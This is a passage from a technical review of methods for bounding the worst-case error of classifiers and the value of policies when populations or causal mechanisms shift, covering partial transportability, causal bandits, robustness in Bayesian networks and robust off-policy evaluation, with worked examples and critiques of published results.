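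So a classifier with over 90% accuracy in both sources could be wrong almost all the time in a target that shares each of its mechanisms with one of the sources. The constraints fix how common each response type is, but not which response types occur with which values of $X$. If the target simply combined the two original mechanisms, the error would again be 9.5%.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that this kind of bound is sharp if all variables are discrete and every combination of values has positive probability. The maximum over canonical models then equals the sharp upper bound over all structural causal models that fit the source distributions and the selection diagram, so replacing the noise with response types does not loosen the bound.

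But the program can be hard to solve. A binary variable with $k$ binary causes has $2^{2^k}$ response types, which is 16 for recovery in the clinic and more than four billion for a variable with five causes. The program also stops being linear when the graph requires some groups of response types to be independent, because the probability of a combination is then a product of unknowns. A solver for the resulting polynomial program may find only a local optimum.

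### Searching with neural networks

To handle larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural causal models. A small neural network produces each variable from its direct causes and random noise, and variables with a hidden common cause share a noise input. The networks for a shared mechanism have the same parameters in both populations. Training fits the networks to the source data while maximizing the classifier's error in the target.

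Their algorithm, Neural-TR, first splits the graph into confounded components, which are groups of variables connected through hidden common causes. If a source shares all the mechanisms in a component with the target, the algorithm fits that component to the source's data once and freezes it. It then searches for the worst case only over the remaining components. In the clinic with a node at $Z$, this would mean fitting the recovery rates from the log and searching only over the share of severe cases.

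In one simulation, the outcome is the parity of ten input bits, flipped by a hidden bit in 20% of cases. A feature $W$ records the hidden bit almost perfectly in both sources, but its mechanism may change in the target, as may the distribution of the inputs. A feature $Z$ copies the outcome 90% of the time and copies $W$ otherwise. The classifier that combines the inputs with $W$ is nearly perfect in the sources, but its worst-case error, estimated with Neural-TR, is about 0.90. Using only the direct causes of the outcome gives an error of 0.20 everywhere. The best rule predicts $Z$, with a reported worst-case error of about 0.05, even though $Z$ is an effect of the outcome. So the common advice to predict from direct causes isn't always the safest, because the safety of using a feature depends on whether the mechanism that produces it can change.

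However, these figures are lower than the true worst cases. If $W$ always recorded the opposite of the hidden bit, which the selection diagram allows, the classifier that uses $W$ would be wrong every time. If $W$ always differed from the outcome, predicting $Z$ would fail in 10% of cases, twice the reported figure. The gap is much larger in the two-variable example, where the reported worst-case error for predicting the opposite of $X$ is 0.18, but the table above gives 0.9575 and satisfies every constraint of the program as printed. The most likely explanation is that the neural search stopped at a local maximum.

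The theorem for the neural version gives a sharp bound only if the data are unlimited and the search finds the true maximum. A search that stops early understates the risk, which is a serious problem for a method that is supposed to give guarantees. The dual forms for the KL and density-ratio balls are safer in this respect, since a poor choice of the dual variable only makes the bound looser. Linear programs also have duals, so a solver can certify its answer, but a neural search provides no such certificate.

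The other experiment used coloured images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell whether a digit is at least five. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, but may be related to it in any way in the target. Jalaldoust and colleagues computed worst-case errors for three standard training methods:

| Training method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Minimise the average error on the sources | about 0.95 |
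| Minimise the error on the worse source | 0.90 |
| Seek features with the same relation to the label in both sources | 0.65 |
| Guess at random | 0.50 |
| Jalaldoust and colleagues' method | about 0.25 |

Their training method, Causal Robust Optimization, alternates between two steps. First, Neural-TR finds a target population on which the current classifier performs badly and generates data from it. The method then adds these data to a collection and retrains the classifier to perform as well as possible on whichever dataset in the collection is worst for it. On the digits, the search first produced images in which green almost always meant a high digit. The next classifier relied on colour, so the search then produced images with the reverse association. Doing well on both sets of images required ignoring colour, and the classifier trained on both had a worst-case error of about 0.25,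 the same as one trained on greyscale images.

The comparison isn't quite fair, as Jalaldoust and colleagues point out. Their method was given the selection diagram, which marks colour as the unstable feature, while the standard methods had no way to use it. The experiment shows that knowing which mechanism may change helps a great deal when that knowledge is correct.

### From classifiers to policies

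The sharpness theorem applies to any function of the target variables, so adapting it to policies takes little work. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, let the bounded quantity be $1-Y$, the reward that is lost. Its largest expected value, subtracted from 1, is the worst-case value of the policy. To bring in the policy, the analyst deletes the response types of $A$ from the target's canonical model and draws the action from $\pi(a\mid z)$ instead. For the clinic's graph this gives

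$$\underline V(\pi)=\min\sum_{z,r}q^*(z,r)\sum_a\pi(a\mid z)\,r(z,a),$$

where $r$ is one of the 16 response types of recovery. The constraints that match the source data and equate shared mechanisms stay as before. They still include the old action mechanism in the source, because the log depends on it. Since $\pi$ is known, the objective is linear in $q^*$. In the clinic, severity and recovery have independent noise, so a node at $Z$ leaves only the share of severe cases free, and the minimum is the 0.5 found earlier.

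Park and Lee compute bounds on rewards for a related problem, the structural causal bandit. An agent knows the causal graph and repeatedly chooses which variables to set and to what values, learning from the rewards. Its regret is the total expected reward it loses by not always taking the best action. Data from other populations could save it many trials, but could also mislead it.

*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) introduces the method with an example that uses data from Houston to choose treatments in Boston. An unrecorded factor is present in 40% of people in Houston and 70% in Boston, and the best treatment is supposed to differ between the cities. It doesn't differ with the functions as printed, because the treatment that should be best in Houston never produces the outcome. It does differ if the outcome depends on blood pressure alone. The drug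 then succeeds in 60% of cases in Houston and 30% in Boston, compared with 40% and 70% without it.

The method has two parts. An algorithm called PATR (for partial transportability) looks for formulas that bound the probability of a reward in the target. It drops the variables that can't affect the reward and splits the rest into confounded components, so that the probability becomes a sum of products with one factor per component. For each factor, it looks for a source with no selection node in that component. If the source's data determine the factor, PATR uses the exact value. Otherwise it falls back on

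$$P(a,y)\le P(y\mid do(a))\le P(a,y)+1-P(a).$$

The lower limit counts the cases that would have had $A=a$ anyway, since setting $A$ to $a$ changes nothing for them. All or none of the remaining cases, a share of $1-P(a)$, could have the outcome $y$. PATR multiplies the factors. A second algorithm, CausalBound, evaluates all the resulting formulas and keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

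Different factors can come from different sources, and some may come from experiments that would be impossible in the target, such as a laboratory study that directly controls a biological process. The resulting bounds are valid, but Park and Lee don't claim that they are sharp. With $d$ components and $z$ candidate expressions for each, there can be $z^d$ formulas.

In one of their examples, $B$ affects $A$ and the reward, $A$ affects the reward, and a hidden variable affects both $A$ and the reward. The mechanism of $A$ may differ in the target, and the only source data come from an experiment that set $B$. With $B=1$ in that experiment, $A$ was 1 in 49.75% of cases, and in 29.35% of cases $A$ was 1 and the reward was obtained. Setting both to 1 in the target therefore yields a reward between 0.2935 and $0.2935+0.5025=0.796$. The six candidate actions have these bounds:

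| Action | Lower bound | True mean reward | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set $B=0$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $B=1$ | 0 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Set $A=0$, $B=0$ | 0.1675 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $A=0$, $B=1$ | 0.2965 | 0.545 | 0.794 |
| Set $A=1$, $B=0$ | 0.8325 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $A=1$, $B=1$ | 0.2935 | 0.59 | 0.796 |

Setting $A=1$ and $B=0$ yields at least 0.8325, so the agent can discard the two actions with upper bounds of 0.794 and 0.796 without trying them. But the source data don't limit the possible reward of the actions that set only $B$, and a better algorithm wouldn't help, because each case shows the reward for only one value of $A$. The changed mechanism could give every case the other value, and the reward might then be zero for all of them.

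Park and Lee's agent also uses the bounds during learning. It caps its optimistic estimate of each action's reward at the upper bound, and explores less if the bounds imply that the reward varies little. Another upper bound comes from imagining that the agent could also control variables it can't actually control. Extra options can't lower the best achievable reward, so any upper bound on the best reward with those options also holds for the real agent.

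The 2025 paper reported large reductions in regret, but the 2026 paper corrects one of its propositions and replaces its results. These are the new mean regrets after 10,000 rounds:

| | Standard exploration rule, no source data | New exploration rule, no source data | New rule with source bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (the example above) | 94.8 | 38.1 | 13.0 |
| Task 2 | 67.1 | 63.8 | 55.4 |
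| Task 3 | 132.7 | 74.1 | 32.2 |

In tasks 1 and 3, more than half of the improvement comes from the new exploration rule, which doesn't depend on transferred data. The source bounds then cut the remaining regret by more than half because they remove actions. In task 2 they remove none, and the gain is small and fragile. Without the additional ceiling, the source bounds raised regret to 123.9, about twice the regret without source data. The upper bound was looser for an inferior action than for the best one, so the agent kept returning to the inferior action. Capping the estimates without adjusting how much the agent explores gave a similar regret of 121.7.

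These experiments provide little evidence about robustness to shifts. The source and target models had identical parameters in all three tasks, so no mechanism changed, and the agent was given the exact source distributions. Park and Lee tested whether valid bounds speed up learning, but didn't test what happens if a selection node is missing.

### When one linear program is enough

A linear program gives a sharp bound that a solver can certify, so it is useful to know in advance when a problem can be written as one. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) gives a criterion for discrete variables in a single population. It applies if each confounded component has at most two hidden causes and the quantity of interest is a weighted sum of probabilities of counterfactual events. A policy's value is such a sum, with weights $\pi(a\mid z)$ on the probabilities that a patient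 has severity $z$ and would recover under action $a$.

The sharp bounds then come from a single linear program, for every possible table of positive probabilities, if and only if three conditions hold:

- The components that the program leaves out must be able to reproduce any data that respect their place in the graph, so that ignoring them loses no constraints.
- Each remaining component must be a single unconfounded variable, or have one hidden cause, or have two of which one affects every variable in the component that has an observed cause. In this last case the two hidden causes must be independent, but the independence can be written as a linear constraint, because the distribution of the other variables is known from the data.
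- The objective must not multiply the unknown response-type distributions of two components.

The last condition depends on the question as well as the graph. Suppose that $X$ affects $Y$, $Y$ affects $Z$ and $Z$ affects $W$, with one hidden cause behind $X$ and $Y$ and another behind $Z$ and $W$. The probability that $Y$ would be 1 if $X$ were set, plus the probability that $W$ would be 1 if $Z$ were set, leads to a linear program. The probability that both would happen is a product of two unknowns, which makes the program bilinear. With three or more such factors, the program is in general polynomial. The theorem does not cover components with more than two hidden causes.

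Bellot also gives an example small enough to check by hand. $X$ affects $W$, $W$ affects $Y$, and a hidden cause affects $X$ and $W$ but not $Y$. In the data, $X$ and $W$ are both 1 in 35% of cases, $X$ is 0 in half of cases, and $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.6 if $W=1$ and 0.4 if $W=0$. If $X$ were set to 1 for everyone, the share with $W=1$ would be between 0.35 and 0.85, so the probability that $Y=1$ would be between 0.47 and 0.57. If the hidden cause also affected $Y$, that probability would be between 0.27 and 0.77. Leaving a hidden link out of the diagram can therefore matter as much as leaving out a selection node.

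Some extra assumptions keep the program linear because they only rule out certain response types. One such assumption is that raising $X$ never lowers $W$. The 25% of cases with $X=0$ and $W=1$ would then keep $W=1$ if $X$ were raised, and the interval narrows to between 0.52 and 0.57. An analyst who knows the direction of an effect in the target but not its size can use this kind of assumption instead of fixing the mechanism or letting it change without limit.

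Bellot's software package, partialid, checks the conditions, computes the interval and reports whether it is sharp. The theorem doesn't cover selection diagrams. The constraints linking the populations in the two-variable example were also linear, so a similar criterion for several populations seems plausible, but none of these papers proves one.

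## Searching for the worst mechanism in a fully specified network

Jalaldoust and colleagues' neural search can miss the worst case without any sign that it has done so. The search is difficult partly because it has to cover every causal model that fits the source data. The problem is simpler if the analyst knows every probability in a network of discrete variables and is unsure only how a few named mechanisms will change. Canonical models are then unnecessary, and two fast algorithms give guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the worst case.

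### The interventional robustness problem

A causal Bayesian network is a causal graph with a probability table for each variable. Each row of a table gives the variable's distribution for one combination of values of its direct causes. In the clinic, the severity table has one row (0.7 and 0.3), and the recovery table has four rows.

Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, add the decision rule to the network as one more variable, computed from the inputs that the rule uses. Measures of performance then become probabilities of events. A false negative, for example, is the event that the rule predicts 0 and the true outcome is 1. They imagine an adversary who may rewrite the tables of a chosen set of variables $W$. The interventional robustness problem is to find

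$$\max_{N'\in\mathcal I(W)}P_{N'}(e),$$

where $e$ is the harmful event and $\mathcal I(W)$ contains every network the adversary can produce.

A parametric intervention changes only the numbers in the tables, which gives the adversary the same freedom as a selection node at each variable in $W$. A structural intervention can also change a variable's direct causes, as long as the graph has no cycles. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to drivers who take a driving class. Risk-seeking drivers may start taking the class, which changes how attendance depends on attitude to risk. If the discount is larger for young drivers, attendance may also start to depend on age, which adds an arrow from age to attendance.

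For a policy whose reward is 0 or 1, $e$ is a failure, and the worst-case value is again 1 minus the maximum.

### Why some worst case is deterministic

The probability of $e$ is a sum over all the complete assignments of values in which $e$ occurs. Each term is a product with exactly one entry from each variable's table, so two entries from the same row never multiply each other. If $\theta_{w\mid u}$ is the probability of value $w$ in row $u$ of one of the adversary's tables, and everything else stays fixed, then

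$$P(e)=c_0+\sum_w\theta_{w\mid u}\,c_w,$$

where $c_0$ and the $c_w$ don't depend on that row. The sum is a weighted average of the $c_w$, so it is largest when all the weight is on the largest one. Starting from any worst case, the adversary can replace the rows one at a time in this way without ever lowering $P(e)$. The result is a worst case in which every variable in $W$ is a deterministic function of its direct causes.

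That function need not be constant. In a small example from Wang and colleagues, an insurer gives a low premium to drivers who have taken a class and are either young with a budget car or older with a luxury car. The adversary controls class attendance and the choice of car, and the harmful event is an accident by someone with a low premium. In the worst case, everyone takes the class, young drivers buy budget cars, and older drivers buy luxury cars, which gives the harmful event a probability of 0.126. If the adversary had to give everyone the same type of car, only one age group would qualify for the low premium, and the highest probability would be 0.0635. Testing only interventions that fix a variable at one value can therefore miss half the risk.

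The search is now finite but can still be enormous. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) describes the same situation for credal networks, which are Bayesian networks where each row may be any distribution in a given set. The extreme probabilities again occur at corners of these sets, and one small network has $4^{18}$ (about 69 billion) potential combinations of corners.

### How hard the exact answer is

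Wang and colleagues show that the problem is about as hard as maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference, which finds the most probable joint values of some variables given evidence about others, while summing over the rest.

The reduction from MAP to the robustness problem adds two variables for each variable $V$ in the query: a guess, which the adversary controls, and a check, which is true if the guess equals $V$. The harmful event is that the evidence occurs and every check is true. If the adversary deterministically guesses a value $v$ for each $V$, the probability of this event equals the joint probability of those values and the evidence, so the guesses that maximize it are the MAP answer.

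The reverse reduction adds a uniformly distributed variable for each row of the adversary's tables, to store the value that the row will produce. When the direct causes take the values for row $u$, the original variable copies the value stored for $u$. The most probable stored values given $e$ then describe the worst intervention. Connecting all the stored values directly to the original variable would create a huge table, so Wang and colleagues pass them through a chain of small selectors.

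*Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) shows that MAP is complete for the class NP$^{\text{PP}}$, because it combines a search through exponentially many candidates with a sum over exponentially many cases to score each one. Even approximating the answer within any given factor is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it for all networks unless P = NP. MAP is also NP-complete on polytrees, which are networks without loops, although ordinary probabilities are easy to compute on them.

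There are exceptions. *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* (de Campos, 2010) gives an efficient approximation scheme, accurate to any chosen tolerance, for networks with bounded treewidth and a bounded number of values per variable. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. The scheme should carry over to robustness, since the reduction at most doubles the treewidth and only multiplies the objective by a constant. But a decision rule with many inputs links them all together, which can make the treewidth large.

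### An upper bound from one pass through a circuit

Wang and colleagues compute an upper bound without the search. They first compile the network and the decision rule into an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications that computes the probability of any event from the table entries. Each addition has one branch for each value of a single variable. Computing an ordinary probability takes one pass from the leaves to the root, in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

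For the worst case, they make three changes:

- The compiler must order the circuit so that, on every path down from the root, the direct causes of an adversarial variable come before the variable itself.
- Every table entry of an adversarial variable becomes 1.
- Every addition that splits on an adversarial variable becomes a maximum.

In the clinic, the circuit for a failure under the treat-everyone policy computes $0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.5=0.22$. If the adversary controls severity, the calculation becomes $\max(0.1,0.5)=0.5$, the same worst-case value as before.

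The order matters because maxima and sums don't commute. If a maximum came above the sum over the variable's direct causes, the adversary would have to pick one value for every setting of those causes, and the result could be too low to be an upper bound. Putting each maximum below those sums lets the adversary choose a value based on the direct causes.

However, the same row of a table can appear at several places in the circuit, and the maxima at those places can occur at different values of that row. A real mechanism must use the same values everywhere. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) proves that for a fully ordered circuit, the bound is the exact worst case for a stronger adversary, which can make each variable depend on everything earlier in the order.

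A variation on their medical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 10% of patients have a severe strain, and half of these test positive. Patients are treated if the test is positive and a symptom is present, or if the test is negative and the symptom is absent. The adversary chooses how often severe cases show the symptom, but can't make the symptom depend on the test. The test and symptom therefore disagree in half of severe cases whatever the adversary chooses, so 5% of all patients are severe and untreated. A circuit that splits on the test first gives a bound of 10%, because it lets the symptom be absent after a positive test and present after a negative one. A circuit that splits on the symptom first gives exactly 5%. Both orders are allowed, so it is worth trying several orders and keeping the lowest bound.

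No choice of order removes the problem in general. *Neural Network Approximators for Marginal MAP in Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) notes that MAP remains NP-hard, even to approximate, on circuits with the usual structural properties.

### A lower bound by best responses

Any specific intervention gives a lower bound on the maximum, so the other algorithm searches for one that makes $e$ likely. It starts with the original tables, goes through the adversary's rows, and replaces each with the deterministic row that makes $e$ most probable given the current values of the others. It repeats this until a full round brings no improvement. There are finitely many deterministic tables and the probability rises in every round before the last, so the procedure must end. The analyst can stop it early and still have a valid lower bound.

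Wang and colleagues describe this as a game in which each row is a player and all players receive the same payoff, $P(e)$. The procedure ends at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can increase the payoff by changing alone. The policy is not a player, so this is not a saddle point between policy and adversary. An equilibrium may not be the worst case. Suppose the adversary controls two binary variables, and $e$ is certain if both are 1, has probability 0.5 if both are 0, and is impossible if they differ. When both are 0, changing either one alone lowers the probability of $e$ from 0.5 to 0, so a search that reaches this point stops and misses the worst case, where both are 1.

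Decision analysts use the same procedure, called single policy updating, to find good strategies when each decision depends on limited information. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011) confirms that the procedure in general guarantees only a local optimum. The paper also gives an exact algorithm and tests it on random problems with up to 150 variables and $10^{64}$ strategies, so some large problems can be solved exactly even though the worst case is hard.

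In policy evaluation, the circuit bound on failures gives a value that the policy is guaranteed to reach. The best-response bound shows how much of the remaining pessimism could be an artefact of the calculation. If the two bounds meet, the guaranteed value is exactly the worst-case value.

### The insurance case

Wang and colleagues' main example is an insurer that predicts whether a customer's medical costs will exceed a thousand. The classifier uses age, driving history and type of car. In the original network, 7.2% of customers have high costs, and false negatives make up 2.5% of all customers. The insurer worries that customers will hide accidents, choose different cars or change the cushioning inside the car. Wang and colleagues modelled these as structural interventions and computed an upper bound for each combination:

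| What customers can manipulate | False negatives, at most | High costs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Type of car | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| Driving history and type of car | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Driving history and cushioning | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Type of car and cushioning | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The bounds for driving history and cushioning rise for different reasons. The classifier always predicts low costs when the driving history is "none", so customers who can change their recorded history can always get a low prediction. The recorded history doesn't affect their actual costs. Cushioning is not an input to the classifier, so changing it can't affect the prediction, but worse cushioning makes high costs more common. The insurer could address the first problem by changing how the classifier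 uses driving history, but would need information about cushioning to address the second.

The 13.9% figure is a limit and probably a poor forecast. Customers who want a lower premium have no reason to make their injuries more expensive, but the adversary chooses whatever cushioning produces the most false negatives. The guarantee also assumes that the other tables are exactly right. Wijk and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing limits on the size of a change, such as an interval around each estimated probability.

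### How close the bounds come

In the main tests, which measured false negatives on three networks, the largest gap between the lower and upper bounds was 0.0158, on the insurance network with six adversarial variables, where the bounds were 0.3275 and 0.3433. The adversary's tables had 248 entries and allowed about $10^{36}$ interventions, yet each algorithm took at most a few seconds. On a liver disease network, the two bounds agreed to the precision reported.

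The appendix contains a larger gap of 0.0307, for false positives in a network about sick newborns. A small gap can also be large relative to the probability of a rare event. In a network for a physics tutoring system, the bounds on false negatives were 0.0014 and 0.00254, so the true worst case could be anywhere from no change to an increase of about 80%.

These gaps don't show which bound is off, but Wijk and colleagues provide some evidence from 768 benchmark queries whose exact answers they could compute. On average, the upper bound was 0.0018 too high and the lower bound was 0.0432 too low. The queries used partly restricted tables and no decision rule, but the results suggest that when the bounds differ, the search for a bad intervention is often the cause.

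Compiling the circuit takes the most computation. Ordering the circuit made it about five times larger for the insurance network and fifteen times larger for the liver network. The liver network's ordered circuit had 123 million connections and took 73 seconds to compile. A full ordering was too demanding for the tutoring network. But once a fully ordered circuit is compiled, the analyst can reuse it for parametric interventions on any set of variables.

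### From events to expected rewards

Rewards often have more than two levels. If the levels are $r_0<r_1<\dots<r_K$, the expected reward is a sum of event probabilities:

$$E[R]=r_0+\sum_{k=1}^K(r_k-r_{k-1})\,P(R\ge r_k).$$

The analyst can use the circuit to bound each probability from below and add the bounds. The sum is a valid lower bound but may not be sharp, because each term may have a different worst case.

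Suppose a policy gives mild cases a drug that cures 60% and partly helps the other 40%, and gives severe cases an operation that cures 70% and does nothing for the rest. If a cure is worth 1 and partial recovery 0.5, the expected reward is 0.8 for mild cases and 0.7 for severe ones. If the adversary controls the mix, the worst-case value is 0.7, reached when every case is severe. But the probability of a cure is lowest, at 0.6, when every case is mild, while the probability of at least partial recovery is lowest, at 0.7, when every case is severe. Minimizing these two probabilities separately gives $0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.6=0.65$, which is lower than any mix would produce. Bounding the probability of each reward level separately gives an even looser bound of 0.6, because the lowest probability of a cure is 0.6 and the lowest probability of partial recovery is 0.

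Cooper (2013), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, describes a device that avoids this loss. Add a binary variable $B$ that depends only on the reward, with

$$P(B=1\mid R=r)=\frac{r-r_0}{r_K-r_0},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad E[R]=r_0+(r_K-r_0)\,P(B=1).$$

The expected reward now depends on the probability of a single event, and the adversary must choose one population for all reward levels. In the example, the highest probability of $B=0$ is 0.3, which gives the correct worst-case value of 0.7. In larger networks, the circuit bound on the probability of $B=0$ can still be too high, but splitting the reward into levels no longer adds to the error.

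## Limiting how far the population or input mix can move

If the mix of patients can change in any way, a policy's worst-case value is its value for the patients who do worst under it. That is too pessimistic for a hospital that expects more severe cases but knows it will still see mild ones. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs*, propose a less pessimistic method called ROPE (robust off-policy evaluation). They argue that an expert can usually say which inputs will shift, but only roughly how far, so the expert names those inputs and the analyst caps the size of their shift. The method assumes that the distribution of rewards for given inputs and actions stays the same as in the log.

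### Capping the shift in chosen inputs

Let $X$ be all the recorded inputs and $Z$ the ones that may shift. ROPE's shift set contains every distribution of the form

$$Q(x,a,y)=\nu(z)\,P(x_{\text{rest}}\mid z)\,\pi(a\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,a),\qquad \frac{\nu(z)}{P(z)}\le\frac1\alpha\ \text{ for all } z,$$

where $x_{\text{rest}}$ is the inputs outside $Z$. This is the density-ratio cap from the joint ball, but it now applies only to $Z$.

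The cap means that $P(z)-\alpha\nu(z)$ is never negative, so $P(z)=\alpha\nu(z)+(1-\alpha)\nu'(z)$ for some distribution $\nu'$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the source population therefore has exactly the target's mix of $Z$. At $\alpha=1$ there is no shift.

Singh and colleagues suggest choosing $\alpha$ from demographic statistics for the places where the policy might be used. In their example, half of the source population is old, and at least 40% of the target population will be. They recommend $\alpha=0.8$, which allows any share of old people from 37.5% to 62.5%. This is slightly more cautious than necessary, since $\alpha=0.83$ would have been enough.

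An earlier version of the work, *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021), describes these shifts as bounded interventions on $Z$ in a causal graph. This is correct if $Z$ comes before the other inputs, as age does. If the target population is older, severity changes according to its relationship with age in the log. But if $Z$ is a test result and severity is another input, a more sensitive test would produce more positive results without making anyone sicker. ROPE's set keeps the distribution of severity given the test result fixed, so it treats the extra positives as additional severe cases. To model the more sensitive test, the analyst would have to change how the test result depends on severity.

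### Averaging within groups first

Let $W$ be the importance weight. Among people with $Z=z$, the average weighted reward $E[WY\mid Z=z]$ is the target policy's value for that group, and no distribution in the set changes it. Only the sizes of the groups can change. The problem is therefore the same as for the density-ratio ball, with group values in place of individual rewards:

$$\underline V=\sup_\eta\left\{\eta-\frac1\alpha E\Big[\big(\eta-E[WY\mid Z]\big)_+\Big]\right\}.$$

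The analyst weights the rewards for the new policy, averages them within each group, and then averages over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the population. In the clinic, $\alpha=0.6$ lets the severe share rise from 0.3 to 0.5. The average is 0.5 for severe patients and 0.9 for the rest, so the maximum, at $\eta=0.9$, is $0.9-(0.3\times0.4)/0.6=0.70$.

Singh and colleagues state this formula for losses, as the minimum over $\eta$ of $\eta+\frac1\delta E[(E[WY\mid Z]-\eta)_+]$. It averages the highest values, so applying it to rewards would give the best case, which is 0.9 in the clinic. In their formula and experiments, $\delta$ equals the $\alpha$ used here, but at one point they define it as $1/\alpha$.

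Averaging within groups makes a large difference. If the analyst skipped it and took the worst 60% of the individual weighted rewards, the result would be about 0.07. In the clinic, 56.5% of these rewards are zero, because the doctors didn't treat the patient or the patient didn't recover. Much of that drop is an artefact of the weights. But even if the analyst could see every patient's outcome under the new policy, the worst 60% of outcomes would average only 0.63, because they would include every patient who failed to recover. A change in the share of severe cases can't select patients by their outcomes, so averaging first removes chance differences between patients and leaves only the differences between groups.

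Adding inputs to $Z$ can lower the bound but never raise it, since smaller groups differ more. If $Z$ includes every input, the bound covers any sufficiently large subpopulation that the inputs can describe. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, use this definition for treatment effects and recommend it for important policy decisions that need to benefit all subpopulations. They add that it may be too conservative if only a few inputs are likely to shift, in which case analysts can restrict $Z$ to those inputs.

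If $Z$ is continuous, each value may appear only once in the log, leaving no group of records to average. For this case, Singh and colleagues assume that group values change smoothly with $Z$. Their estimator in effect pools records with similar values of $Z$ and adds a penalty that grows with the distance between them. It targets a more conservative bound than the exact formula does. It also needs an auxiliary variable for every pair of records, which comes to four million for the 2,000 records in their simulation.

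In that simulation, they shifted one of two inputs and compared each method's estimate with the policy's true value in the new population. The plain average of the logged rewards was accurate when there was almost no shift, ROPE did well for moderate shifts, and a joint ball was the most accurate for large ones. This isn't good evidence for the joint ball. ROPE's cap was 1.25, so the large shifts fell outside its set, and they would also fall outside a joint ball with the same cap, because capping the ratio for whole records also caps it for $Z$. The joint ball was closer to the truth only because its bound was lower. Accuracy is also an odd test of a lower bound, because a bound safely below the true value scores worse.

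The other bandit experiment used records of 5,528 patients taking warfarin, an anticoagulant whose correct dose varies between people. The reward was 1 if the policy chose the correct dose, which the data include for every patient. Singh and colleagues removed some patients with a recorded race, which raised the share whose race was unknown. The policy was less accurate for patients of unknown race, so its value fell. ROPE, with race as $Z$, estimated the new value more accurately than importance weighting alone or the joint ball.

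The joint ball had a mean squared error of about 0.7, or a typical miss of more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a cap of 1.25, wrong doses can become at most 25% more common, so an exact joint bound would be at most 0.25 too low. Most of the error must therefore have come from how the bound was estimated, perhaps by taking the tail of the weighted rewards directly. ROPE's result is more convincing, although the test suited it because the shift affected exactly the input that ROPE assumes will change.

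### Decisions in sequence

A Markov decision process extends the bandit to repeated decisions. In state $s$, the policy chooses an action $a$, which brings a reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The value is the expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma<1$.

Singh and colleagues split the next state into a part $s'_1$ that may shift and a part $s'_2$ that keeps its logged distribution given $s'_1$:

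$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\nu(s'_1\mid s,a)\,P_0(s'_2\mid s,a,s'_1),\qquad \frac{\nu(s'_1\mid s,a)}{P_0(s'_1\mid s,a)}\le\frac1\alpha.$$

This defines a set $\mathcal U(s,a)$ of transition distributions for each state and action. The overall shift set is rectangular, meaning it contains every way of choosing one distribution from each $\mathcal U(s,a)$. For example, if there is one state with two actions, and each action has two possible transition distributions, the shift set contains four environments.

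Because the choices are independent, the analyst can find the worst case one step at a time. In each state, it is the transition distribution with the lowest expected value from then on. The worst-case value therefore satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{P\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\right].$$

The inner minimum is the same tail average as in the bandit. The analyst averages $V(s')$ over $s'_2$ for each value of $s'_1$, then averages the results over the worst fraction $\alpha$. To solve the equation, they start with $V=0$ everywhere and repeatedly replace $V$ with the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge.

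The transition probabilities come from counts in the log. Singh and colleagues state that, if the sets are KL balls, the resulting error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of records per state and action. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it leaves an error term that depends on the radius and doesn't shrink with more data. The rate does hold for the density-ratio sets in their experiments, since each update magnifies an error in the transition probabilities by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$.

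A rectangular set lets each step shift independently, which makes the bound more pessimistic. Suppose that a patient recovers only if their glucose is low on the first day and high on the second. In the log, half of the readings on each day are high and half are low, so 25% of patients recover. Let the cap be 1.6, so that each probability can range from 0.2 to 0.8. If the probability of a high reading must be the same on both days, recovery falls to 16% at worst. But a rectangular set also includes a population whose readings are mostly high on the first day and mostly low on the second, in which only 4% recover. Small shifts can also accumulate over many steps. With a cap of 1.25 at every step, a particular 20-step course of illness can become 87 times as likely.

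Singh and colleagues compared ROPE with a version that caps the shift in the whole next state. The first test used a 6-by-6 grid with a cliff along one edge, where the policy moves at random and the reward is −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. The state also includes a noise variable, which ROPE holds fixed and which has its own small reward. The second test used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 1,440 states, where the reward is 1 for discharge and −1 for death, and ROPE lets only the glucose dynamics shift.

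| | Cliff, $\alpha=0.8$ | Cliff, $\alpha=0.4$ | Sepsis, $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | −1,136 | −1,136 | −0.037 |
| ROPE | −1,191 | −1,416 | −0.662 |
| Joint ball at each step | −1,222 | −1,448 | −0.939 |

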